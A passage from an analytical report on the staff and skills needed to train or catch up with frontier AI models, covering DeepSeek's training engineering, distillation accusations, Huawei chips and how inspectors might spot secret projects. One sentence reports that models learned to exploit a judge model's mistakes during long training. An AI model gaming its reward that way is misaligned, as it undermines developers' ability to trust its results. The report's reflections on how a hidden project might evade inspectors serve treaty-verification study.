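The 400-gigabyte figure includes traffic in both directions. In one direction, DeepSeek could send about 160 gigabytes a second from one chip to another in the same server, but only about 40 to a chip in a different server.

### How DeepSeek kept its chips busy

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design saved arithmetic but made the chips exchange more data. In most layers, V3 sends each word fragment to nine groups of parameters, called experts. One expert handles every fragment, and the other eight are chosen from 256. DeepSeek spread the 256 over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each fragment had to travel to its experts and back in each of these layers. According to the V3 technical report, moving the data took about as long as the arithmetic. Chips that waited for each transfer to finish before computing would have been idle about half the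 time.

The engineers cut this traffic by restricting which experts a fragment could use, in effect changing how DeepSeek's model works to suit the cabling. V3 can choose a fragment's eight experts from at most four servers. If sending one copy to another server takes time t, sending copies to eight servers would take 8t, but this limit keeps the time to 4t or less. When two of the experts are in the same server, the data crosses the slow network once and NVLink carries it to the second chip.

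A scheduling method called DualPipe hides much of the remaining delay. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips and cut the training text into small batches that pass forward through all the stages and then backward. The last stage has nothing to do until the first batch reaches it, and other stages have similar gaps, called bubbles. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another, so a chip can calculate for one batch while the data for the other travels.

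DeepSeek's published code for *DualPipe* (2025) includes formulas for idle time. In the table, P is the number of stages, F the time one stage takes for a forward pass, B the time for a backward pass, W the part of B spent on the weights, and F&B the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. The worked example assumes 16 stages, B = 2F, W = F and F&B = 3F.

| Schedule | Idle time | Example | Copies of the weights |
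|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B, the standard method | (P − 1)(F + B) | 45F | 1 |
| ZB1P | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15F | 1 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 14F | 2 |

On these assumptions, ZB1P, which four researchers at Sea AI Lab, part of a Singaporean internet company, had published in 2023, already offered nearly all the reduction in bubbles. DualPipe's main advantage is that it overlaps the traffic with the arithmetic, but it stores the weights twice. Zhao and colleagues measured 19.9 seconds for each step of V3's training. The chips worked on overlapped pairs for 14 of those seconds and sat idle in bubbles for about two.

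Sending the data also uses part of the chip. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the H800's 132 small processors for communication. Its engineers wrote some of the communication code in PTX, a language one level below CUDA, which most people use to program Nvidia's chips. In tests of DeepSeek's *DeepEP* (2025), the released version of this code, data moved between servers at 43 to 47 gigabytes a second over connections with a maximum of about 50.

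DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Most developers were using 16-bit numbers, which take twice as long to send and which an H800 processes about half as fast. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values. Engineers multiply the numbers by a scale factor to fit them into the available range, but one very large number makes the scale coarser for all the numbers that share it, and the smallest may round to zero. DeepSeek gave a separate scale factor to every 128 values passing through the model and to every 128 × 128 block of weights, so an extreme value could reduce precision only within its own group.

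The H800 chip also introduces rounding errors when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. It keeps only 13 bits of each fraction, so the errors accumulate over thousands of additions. To limit them, DeepSeek's code regularly moves the partial sums to another part of the chip that adds more precisely. Zhao and colleagues tested the 8-bit method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it on V3, and the loss of accuracy was below 0.25 per cent. They also tried a logarithmic number format, which was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit numbers, but dropped it because converting the data could add 50 to 100 per cent to the time.

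Multi-head latent attention mainly helps after pre-training, by reducing the memory a model needs while it is running. A running model stores some numbers for every fragment of the conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. These take up 70 kilobytes per fragment in V3, compared with 516 in Llama 3.1 405B. The saving also helps in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many answers for developers to reward.

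### How well did it work?

Engineers measure this kind of success by utilisation, which is the useful arithmetic a chip performs as a share of the most it could perform. An H800 can do at most 989 × 10¹² 16-bit operations a second. For V3's full training run, that gives

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.788 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 33 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues report 39 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the 2.788 million hours include 124,000 for post-training and for teaching the model to handle longer texts. The rule of thumb also leaves out the work of relating each fragment to earlier ones, which raises the arithmetic from 222 billion operations per fragment to about 250 billion. With both corrections, the result is

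250 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 39 per cent.

The V3 report also says that training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion fragments. Multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion fragments used in training gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000 chip-hours, so DeepSeek probably calculated the total from a measured speed and the length of the run. If so, the total leaves out any hours lost to crashes. These may have been few, since DeepSeek also reported that training was remarkably stable and that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model.

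Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives utilisation for each stage of pre-training. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on predicting AI hardware performance, summarises these figures as 38 to 43 per cent. Arcee's account of Trinity Large, a more recent model trained for 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, allows a rough calculation of utilisation.

| Model | Chips | Share of 16-bit maximum |
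|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46 per cent, *MLSYSIM* |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | 38 to 43 per cent, *MLSYSIM* |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 39 per cent, Zhao and colleagues |
| Trinity Large (Arcee, 2026) | 2,048 B300s | About 10 per cent, rule of thumb |

Differences of a few points mean little. Zhao and colleagues get either 39 or 44 per cent for V3, depending on which of two common ways they use to count attention. V3 also benefited from 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's maximum is twice as high, so its score makes DeepSeek look somewhat better than it should.

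DeepSeek's chips therefore did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as Meta's. The big saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. The engineers managed to train that design at a normal speed despite its heavy data traffic between chips and the H800's slow links.

A team that lacked DeepSeek's skill and couldn't overlap traffic with arithmetic might need roughly twice as many chip-hours, or about $11 million worth instead of $5.6 million. It could also avoid expert traffic by training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which would take about 11 times DeepSeek's chip-hours. Either would be a serious problem for a laboratory that is short of chips. A government with plenty could use more of them, provided its engineers were good enough to finish the run.

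### How many people did the work?

DeepSeek's more specialised publications are a better guide to its systems engineers than the contributor list in the V3 report, which doesn't separate them from other researchers. The oldest, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), describes the cluster of 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought for its own use.

| Publication | People named | Of those, also on the Fire-Flyer paper |
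|---|---|---|
| *DualPipe* | 3 | 3 |
| *DeepEP* | 9 | 6 |
| *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* | 15 | 9 |
| *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* | 52 | — |

The first three lists contain 18 different people, and all four contain 61. The 18 include some who mainly designed models, as well as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, one of DualPipe's three named developers, but the lists may also omit people who helped. Six names appear on both the *DeepEP* list and the *Insights* list, so the capture–recapture formula gives a total of 15 × 9 / 6, or about 22. That is probably too low, because senior engineers are more likely to appear on both. 61 is closer to an upper limit, since it includes everyone credited for the older cluster.

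The commit histories of the released code can't narrow this down, because they begin after the work was finished. DeepSeek created the public repository for DeepEP on 17 February 2025 and the one for DualPipe on 26 February, about two months after it released V3.

The Fire-Flyer paper helps explain where the skill came from. An and colleagues built their cluster from a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot, and they wrote their own software to make up for the slower connections. They report that the cluster reached 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system, used less than 60 per cent of the power and cost about half as much to build. Half of the 18 people had therefore already worked on getting good results from poorly connected chips before they had to work with the H800.

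### Can other teams download the skill?

One view is that skill in low-level systems engineering can't be written down, belongs to a few dozen people, and limits what everyone else can do. Its supporters can point to DeepEP, where DeepSeek's engineers did something very few programmers would have tried. Nvidia's chips have an instruction for reading data that isn't changing. It is fast because the chip can reuse a copy stored nearby. The engineers used it on data that was changing, where the copy might be out of date and Nvidia doesn't guarantee correct results. After getting some wrong results and checking the documentation, they guessed that one extra setting would prevent the problem on H800s and similar chips, and their tests confirmed it.

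But anyone can now copy the trick, which is a line of code published with an explanation and a switch to turn it off on other chips. DeepSeek released a large part of its software over five days in February 2025. *DualPipe Explained* (2025), a guide written that week, lists code for attention, mixture-of-experts communication and 8-bit arithmetic, along with DualPipe and recordings of how DeepSeek's software used the chips' time. The opposing view is that these libraries let other teams download what once took a rare skill to build.

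Other engineers quickly improved the code. One day after DeepSeek created the repository, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) published *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, which showed how to remove the second copy of the weights with very little loss. These four Sea AI Lab researchers had also invented ZB1P, so at least one company far from the frontier already employed people who could improve DeepSeek's work.

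Nvidia later built a version of DeepEP that trains V3 14 per cent faster than the original, and *MT DeepEP* adapts the library to chips made by Moore Threads, a Chinese competitor. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on V3's, including its compressed attention memory. But according to its report, Moonshot rejected DualPipe because storing the weights twice would take too much memory, and it used 8-bit numbers only for storage, not for calculations. Moonshot evidently had engineers who could judge which parts of DeepSeek's method were worth copying.

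All of these adopters were already experts, so they show that more than one team has the skill, but not that a team without it could rely on downloaded software. Arcee is a better test, because its team of about 30 people trained a large mixture-of-experts model, Trinity, on newly available chips, though another start-up, Prime Intellect, supplied the cluster. Utilisation was about 10 per cent, which may reflect less experience, but Trinity also uses an unusually small share of its parameters for each token, and chips this fast are harder to keep busy. Arcee did finish the run, which matters more to a secret programme than efficient use of hardware.

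Some of the work still takes skills that people mostly learn by running a cluster, because a published library can't fix a faulty one. Zhao and colleagues describe network links that drop out, chips that fail in the middle of a run, and calculation errors that the hardware doesn't detect and that can damage a model.

Still, a shortage of chips seems to have limited DeepSeek more than a shortage of skill. Its engineers designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but according to Zhao and colleagues, they installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

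### What happened on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's engineers faced their hardest test when they had to work on unfamiliar hardware. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of R1. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) cites the newspaper's three sources, who described persistent technical problems in training the next model, R2, on those chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model).

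Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train R2 on its Ascend chips, but together they couldn't complete a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips* lists the causes as instability, slower links between chips and inferior software, and gives these problems as the main reason R2 missed its planned May release. These accounts retell the same newspaper story, so they don't confirm one another.

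If the story is right, a team with some of the best systems engineers in the field could not train its model on Huawei's chips even with Huawei's help. DeepSeek had already coped with slow links between H800 chips, so instability and poor software were probably the bigger obstacles. Anyone who uses Nvidia's chips benefits from nearly 20 years of work by Nvidia's programmers, who aren't listed as authors on AI laboratories' papers. On Ascend chips, DeepSeek and Huawei had to do much of that work themselves.

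DeepSeek made its software easier to move to other chips when it built V4. Xu and colleagues describe using TileLang, a language in which engineers specify a calculation in fairly general terms and software works out the detailed instructions for the chip. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Huawei's hardware when it released a preview in April 2026, and Huawei said its chips had done some of the training. That could mean anything from a small test to a large part of the run.

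Other engineers then continued V4's training on Ascend chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's statement that the whole model was post-trained on a cluster of 1,000 chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper published a month later, probably describes the same project. But post-training can be much less demanding than pre-training, as it was for R1. In the same week as the Shenzhen announcement, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

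On 30 September 2026, 16 months after R2 was supposed to appear, DeepSeek released versions of DeepEP and several other libraries for Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) argue that neither company could have done this alone, because Huawei lacks a frontier laboratory to prove that its chips work and DeepSeek can't buy all the computing it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

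DeepSeek's next model, V5, may show whether they are right. DeepSeek plans to train it on Huawei Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper's unnamed industry sources, cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But that code is for inference, which Huawei's chips could already handle in 2025.

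### Whom would an inspector have to watch?

Systems engineers are a smaller group to watch than everyone who works on a model. A secret programme with few chips would badly want them, so an inspector who knew who they were might notice if several changed jobs at once.

Finding these engineers in advance would be difficult. At least half of the 18 had worked on High-Flyer's cluster, experience that wouldn't have appeared in any list of frontier-model authors. Supercomputing centres, trading firms and chipmakers employ people with similar skills. Most of their engineers couldn't do what DeepSeek's did, but an inspector couldn't tell from job titles which ones could.

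The choice of chips also affects how many people would know about a secret project. A government that already owns Nvidia chips can use Nvidia's software and DeepSeek's published code without telling either company. If it had to rely on less mature chips, it would probably need help from the manufacturer's engineers, as DeepSeek did, and more people would then know about the project. Export controls could therefore make a secret project easier to discover as well as slower, though this effect will weaken as DeepSeek and Huawei publish more of their software.

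## Does catching up need fewer people than leading?

Catching up probably takes fewer people, because a follower can skip much of the exploratory research, though it still has to build and train the model. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months with 18 core contributors, but it already had a strong base model, thousands of chips and its own training method. OpenAI and Anthropic say that Chinese laboratories also rely on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They have published some evidence that this happens, but very little about how much it helps.

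### What a follower is spared

A laboratory that knows something is possible doesn't have to spread its researchers over several goals that might all fail. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile and gives an example from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any rival, but it described the method only in outline. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built RoseTTAFold without knowing AlphaFold 2's exact design or how DeepMind had trained it. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a standard set of proteins, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2, with perhaps half the computing. The academics' laboratory, however, had worked on protein structure for decades.

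A follower can also save months of experiments by avoiding methods that have already failed for others. In the first version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek described two approaches that had not worked: scoring each step of the model's reasoning, and searching through many possible next steps as a chess program does. Many groups trying to copy OpenAI had been working on one or both. But a method that fails for one team may work for another. That same month, researchers at Microsoft reported good results from combining the two in small models.

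Published methods save later teams design work. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reported that they had used DeepSeek's method to train a small open model to solve a number puzzle, using less than $30 of chip time. Their model was nowhere near the frontier, but it showed that others could follow the published method.

Open weights save the most labour, because the follower doesn't need to pre-train a model. DeepSeek took several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of which its own models had produced. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 for DeepSeek's R1 model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1 to R1's 71.5. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, one person, Zhibin Gou, led this work. Starting from open weights doesn't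 guarantee a strong model, since the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 per cent on AIME.

The same case shows that distillation lets developers have a stronger model produce worked solutions instead of paying specialists to write and check them. They can also use the stronger model to grade their own model's answers.

Finally, people who change employers bring unwritten knowledge, such as which problems to expect in a large training run. Mistral's three founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and two of them had worked on Meta's first Llama model. About five months after founding the company, they released a model that on most tests beat a Meta model almost twice its size. DeepSeek, however, seems to have managed with few or no such recruits, judging by the records of its staff.

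Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas is enough to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leaders kept improving. The leaders also learn from the followers by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. Prospectuses from Z.ai and MiniMax show that both companies still spend far more on experiments and other research computing than on final training runs.

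OpenAI divides its research computing in much the same way as Z.ai, so Z.ai saved almost nothing in proportion, but OpenAI's total was about 23 times as large. The spending figures don't show whether Z.ai was able to skip most of the experiments or couldn't afford them and accepted a weaker model.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Unlike earlier models, it reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said it had taught the model to do this with reinforcement learning, and that accuracy improved both with more of this training and with more time to think. It reported that the full version, o1, scored 74 per cent on AIME. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, but hid the reasoning from users and did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the data. Other laboratories therefore knew what result to aim for and roughly how OpenAI had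 achieved it.

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. The next day the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, including code for a method that rewards a model only when software confirms that its answer is right. Alibaba released a reasoning model a week after that. DeepSeek published R1, with its weights and a paper, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview.

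The 130 days may not measure how long the work took. DeepSeek hasn't said when it began, and OpenAI had presumably finished o1-preview some time before releasing it. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic technique within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, although Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until after R1.

DeepSeek already had one important ingredient. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each one's reward with the group's average:

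Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards.

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training makes such answers more or less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore need questions that their model can solve sometimes but not always.

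The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. This is especially hard when the answer involves long reasoning, because later steps may contradict early ones. GRPO doesn't need the second model, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

DeepSeek's researchers still had to find out how little else they needed. They took the base version of V3, skipped the usual stage of training on human examples, and rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. They did not use another model to judge the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during long training. This experimental model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or about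 5.3 million answers in all. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, slightly above the figure OpenAI had announced for o1. It also began to check and revise its own work, although nobody had given it examples of that.

R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English with Chinese and its reasoning was difficult to read. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3's base version on a few thousand examples of R1-Zero's reasoning, which human annotators had helped to rewrite. It then alternated reinforcement learning with more training on examples. The first round of this work lowered the AIME score to 59 per cent, and later rounds brought it back to 79.8. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used rule-based rewards until the reasoning skills were secure, and only then added rewards from models that imitate human preferences.

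A lot of the labour went into assembling questions with checkable answers, and OpenAI's announcement didn't help with any of it. DeepSeek's team collected 26,000 problems in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 17,000 in programming. Many of the programming problems came from contests that don't publish the tests they use to mark entries. DeepSeek therefore had an earlier model write new tests, and kept those that accepted known correct programs and rejected known faulty ones.

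*DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors and describes their work. Six built the software for reinforcement learning and kept it stable. Two, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, showed that rewarding final answers was enough to produce long reasoning. Most of the others worked on data, rewards and evaluation for particular subjects. The paper also credits 176 other people, for a total of 194, compared with the 265 on OpenAI's list for o1. By that measure DeepSeek needed only about a quarter fewer people, though neither list was made for comparison. The 18 core contributors are a fairer guide to the extra work a laboratory would have to do to follow o1 if it already had a model like V3.

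R1 might also owe something to OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally add OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pre-training, which is narrower than a general denial. But R1-Zero's reasoning training used only DeepSeek's own questions and the model's own attempts at them, which left little room for copying o1. Moonshot published a reasoning model on the same day as R1, also trained without step-by-step scoring or tree search, so two lean labs had arrived at the same simple approach, apparently independently.

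### How much did distillation contribute?

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after R1 appeared, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said it had traced some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News.

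Anthropic made more specific accusations eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms by using its model, Claude, to improve their own. It cited technical records of the traffic and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

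Anthropic has since accused Alibaba as well. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the first total, for April to June 2026, and ThePrint gives the second, for May to July. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't simply be added. The last column is based on 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, a rough figure from Nathan Lambert that Epoch AI cites.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
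|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba, first accusation | 28.8 million | 290 billion |
| Alibaba, second accusation | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

These are large quantities for post-training. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples for the Qwen models came to about 4 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's own alleged total is much smaller, with fewer than a fifth as many exchanges as the Qwen set had examples, so it is hard to attribute much of its success to Claude unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic. But Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and an accurate grade could be worth more than an ordinary example. The figures also don't cover whatever DeepSeek may have taken from OpenAI.

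On 30 September, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* adds that the campaign began on 1 July and involved more than 15,000 users. OpenAI wasn't sure they all belonged to one group, but it linked a core of them to Moonshot. The article suggests that the outputs may have helped train Kimi K3. They are unlikely to have helped much, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, before the busiest days OpenAI described, 24 and 25 July.

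More recently, The Information's anonymous sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train two later models, V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. No published logs or training data confirm this. If it is true, K3.1 Pro was still 18 points behind the best model on the Artificial Analysis index in November, despite heavy use of a leading model's outputs.

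Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). When American officials made similar claims about K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fortune (2026) also asked where illicit copying ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when a company distills its own models.

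The accusers have commercial reasons to make their case. Anthropic defends export controls by arguing that its rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Its records, if accurate, are evidence that the laboratories collected outputs, but not of how much those outputs improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the outputs. SCSP broadly shares the accusers' concerns, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that no outside party has verified the numbers. The paper adds that we can't tell from a shrinking gap in benchmark scores whether the cause is distillation or good engineering.

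Independent evidence shows that distillation is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. Its report, which The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes companies training smaller models for selected skills and notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. ASIS International reported that a White House memo of April 2026 made a similar concession, warning that distilled models could appear comparable "on select benchmarks".

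The best independent estimate is Epoch AI's guess that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing, but not ten times less. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation explains at most a sixfold saving in that case. Another is that people preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time, though the smaller model does much worse on some tests, especially of factual knowledge. Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy, and none of it comes from a laboratory copying a competitor.

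None of these estimates measures labour. Distillation clearly replaces some annotators and subject experts, but it doesn't replace the engineers who run the cluster. Lambert also argues that strong reasoning usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still needs people to build a system for it. ByteDance provides a partial comparison. According to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026), the company barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. A company of ByteDance's size could make up for this with staff and chips that a lean lab doesn't have.

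### What the leaders could learn from lean labs

Small labs have also developed methods that larger organisations adopted, so at least some of their staff do more than copy others' work. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Alibaba, a far larger company, used to train its Qwen3 models. Nvidia has used it as well.

A laboratory with plenty of chips could probably have trained something like R1-Zero without GRPO. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a small model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less computing and tuning, which matters most to a team short of computing power and time for tuning.

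Moonshot showed that a promising new optimiser, Muon, worked at full scale. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its weights, and for years nearly everyone used one called Adam or a close variant. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed Muon in late 2024 and tested it on small models. In February 2025, Moonshot reported that Muon reached the same result as the standard method with about half the computing. When its engineers used Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, some of the model's internal values grew dangerously large. They added a correction that limited these values, and completed the run without the sudden jumps in error that often disrupt training. Z.ai, which has more than twice Moonshot's staff, also used Muon for its GLM-4.5, and OpenAI hired Jordan.

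Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use these methods in their best models, because these companies no longer publish such details. They may have invented equivalents earlier and kept them secret. Counting published innovations therefore exaggerates the share that comes from lean labs, which publish more.

The larger breakthroughs have still come from the leaders. Epoch AI lists the transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with size, and the reasoning model, all from Google and OpenAI. It also doubts that laboratories with less computing will discover things faster. GRPO and Moonshot's work on Muon made known kinds of model cheaper or easier to train, while o1 introduced a new kind. These two kinds of advance overlap, since cheaper training also lets a team train a better model. But no lean lab has yet used its inventions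 to take a clear lead.

### If the frontier stopped moving

A treaty that halted frontier development would remove the follower's main disadvantage, which is that the leaders keep improving while it catches up. Spending three months on a training run or a year on failed experiments would no longer put it further behind. A hidden team could also do jobs one after another instead of at the same time, as a competitive laboratory does. It could therefore be smaller than DeepSeek's team, if it had the chips and could stay secret for the extra time this would take.

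The team wouldn't have to start from nothing either. Anyone could save the open weights available when the treaty took effect, and in 2026 the best of these were less than a year behind the leaders. Post-training them takes little computing. For one pass through 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model, the usual rule gives

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

less than a thousandth of the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. This wouldn't be enough to reach the frontier, but it shows how much of the work would already be done before the project began.

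A team trying to go beyond the frozen frontier would have no stronger model to learn from, and no one else would have shown that the next step was possible or ruled out the dead ends. The team would need people who can choose promising ideas, and enough computing power to test many that fail. GRPO and the work on Muon suggest that lean labs employ some such people. No existing case shows whether a few dozen of them could pass the frontier in secret, with far fewer chips than OpenAI had for o1. The concentration claim is therefore more plausible for a project trying to pass the frontier than for one trying to match it.

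Catching up would also become harder if the leaders stopped publishing their methods and offering their models to the public. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's claim that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by roughly 90 to 99 per cent. It also reports that the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, so one company's restrictions may achieve little unless the others do the same. Limiting access to the strongest models doesn't stop distillation entirely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, the most capable it has.

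The timing of such restrictions would matter a great deal. If leaders kept sharing until a treaty began, a hidden project could still use every paper, set of weights and saved output from before that date. If they had stopped a year or two earlier, the project would have to rediscover what the leaders had learned since, or recruit people who already knew it, many of whom a halt would put out of work.

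## Does a burst of hiring give away a new frontier project?

A burst of hiring usually doesn't give away a new frontier project on its own. When xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, announced its first model, outsiders knew of only about a dozen technical staff. xAI advertised few jobs until the year it reached the frontier. Rapid hiring is also common among companies that never train a frontier model. Inspectors could learn more from the names of a new company's recruits, and from whether it also obtains thousands of chips.

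### xAI, month by month

The table lists the main steps and when the public found out about each one.

| Date | What happened | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk incorporates X.AI in Nevada | 14 April |
| By April 2023 | Musk buys thousands of Nvidia chips | April, from press reports |
| May 2023 | Kyle Kosic, an engineer, joins from OpenAI | 12 July |
| 12 July 2023 | xAI names its founding team | Same day |
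| By September 2023 | xAI signs a contract to train on Oracle's cloud | September |
| 3 November 2023 | xAI announces Grok-1 | Same day |
| Around May 2024 | Work starts on the Colossus cluster in Memphis | The plan on 26 May, the site on 5 June |
| Early September 2024 | Colossus comes online | 2 September |
| February 2025 | xAI releases Grok-3 | Same month |

ETCentric's *Musk Staffs xAI with Execs from Top Technology Companies* (2023) reports that rumours of Musk's plans had been circulating since February 2023. The Nevada filing listed him as sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. It took five weeks to surface, as the date in ABS-CBN's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) shows.

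X.AI had its chips before it had most of its staff. In mid-April, ETCentric's *Elon Musk Announces New Artificial Intelligence Venture X.AI* (2023) described a company with "a handful of staff" and 10,000 Nvidia chips. Most of the press saw it as a rival to OpenAI, but some analysts thought Musk wanted it for his planned "everything app". His public statements didn't make his plans clearer, because in the month he incorporated the company he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful models.

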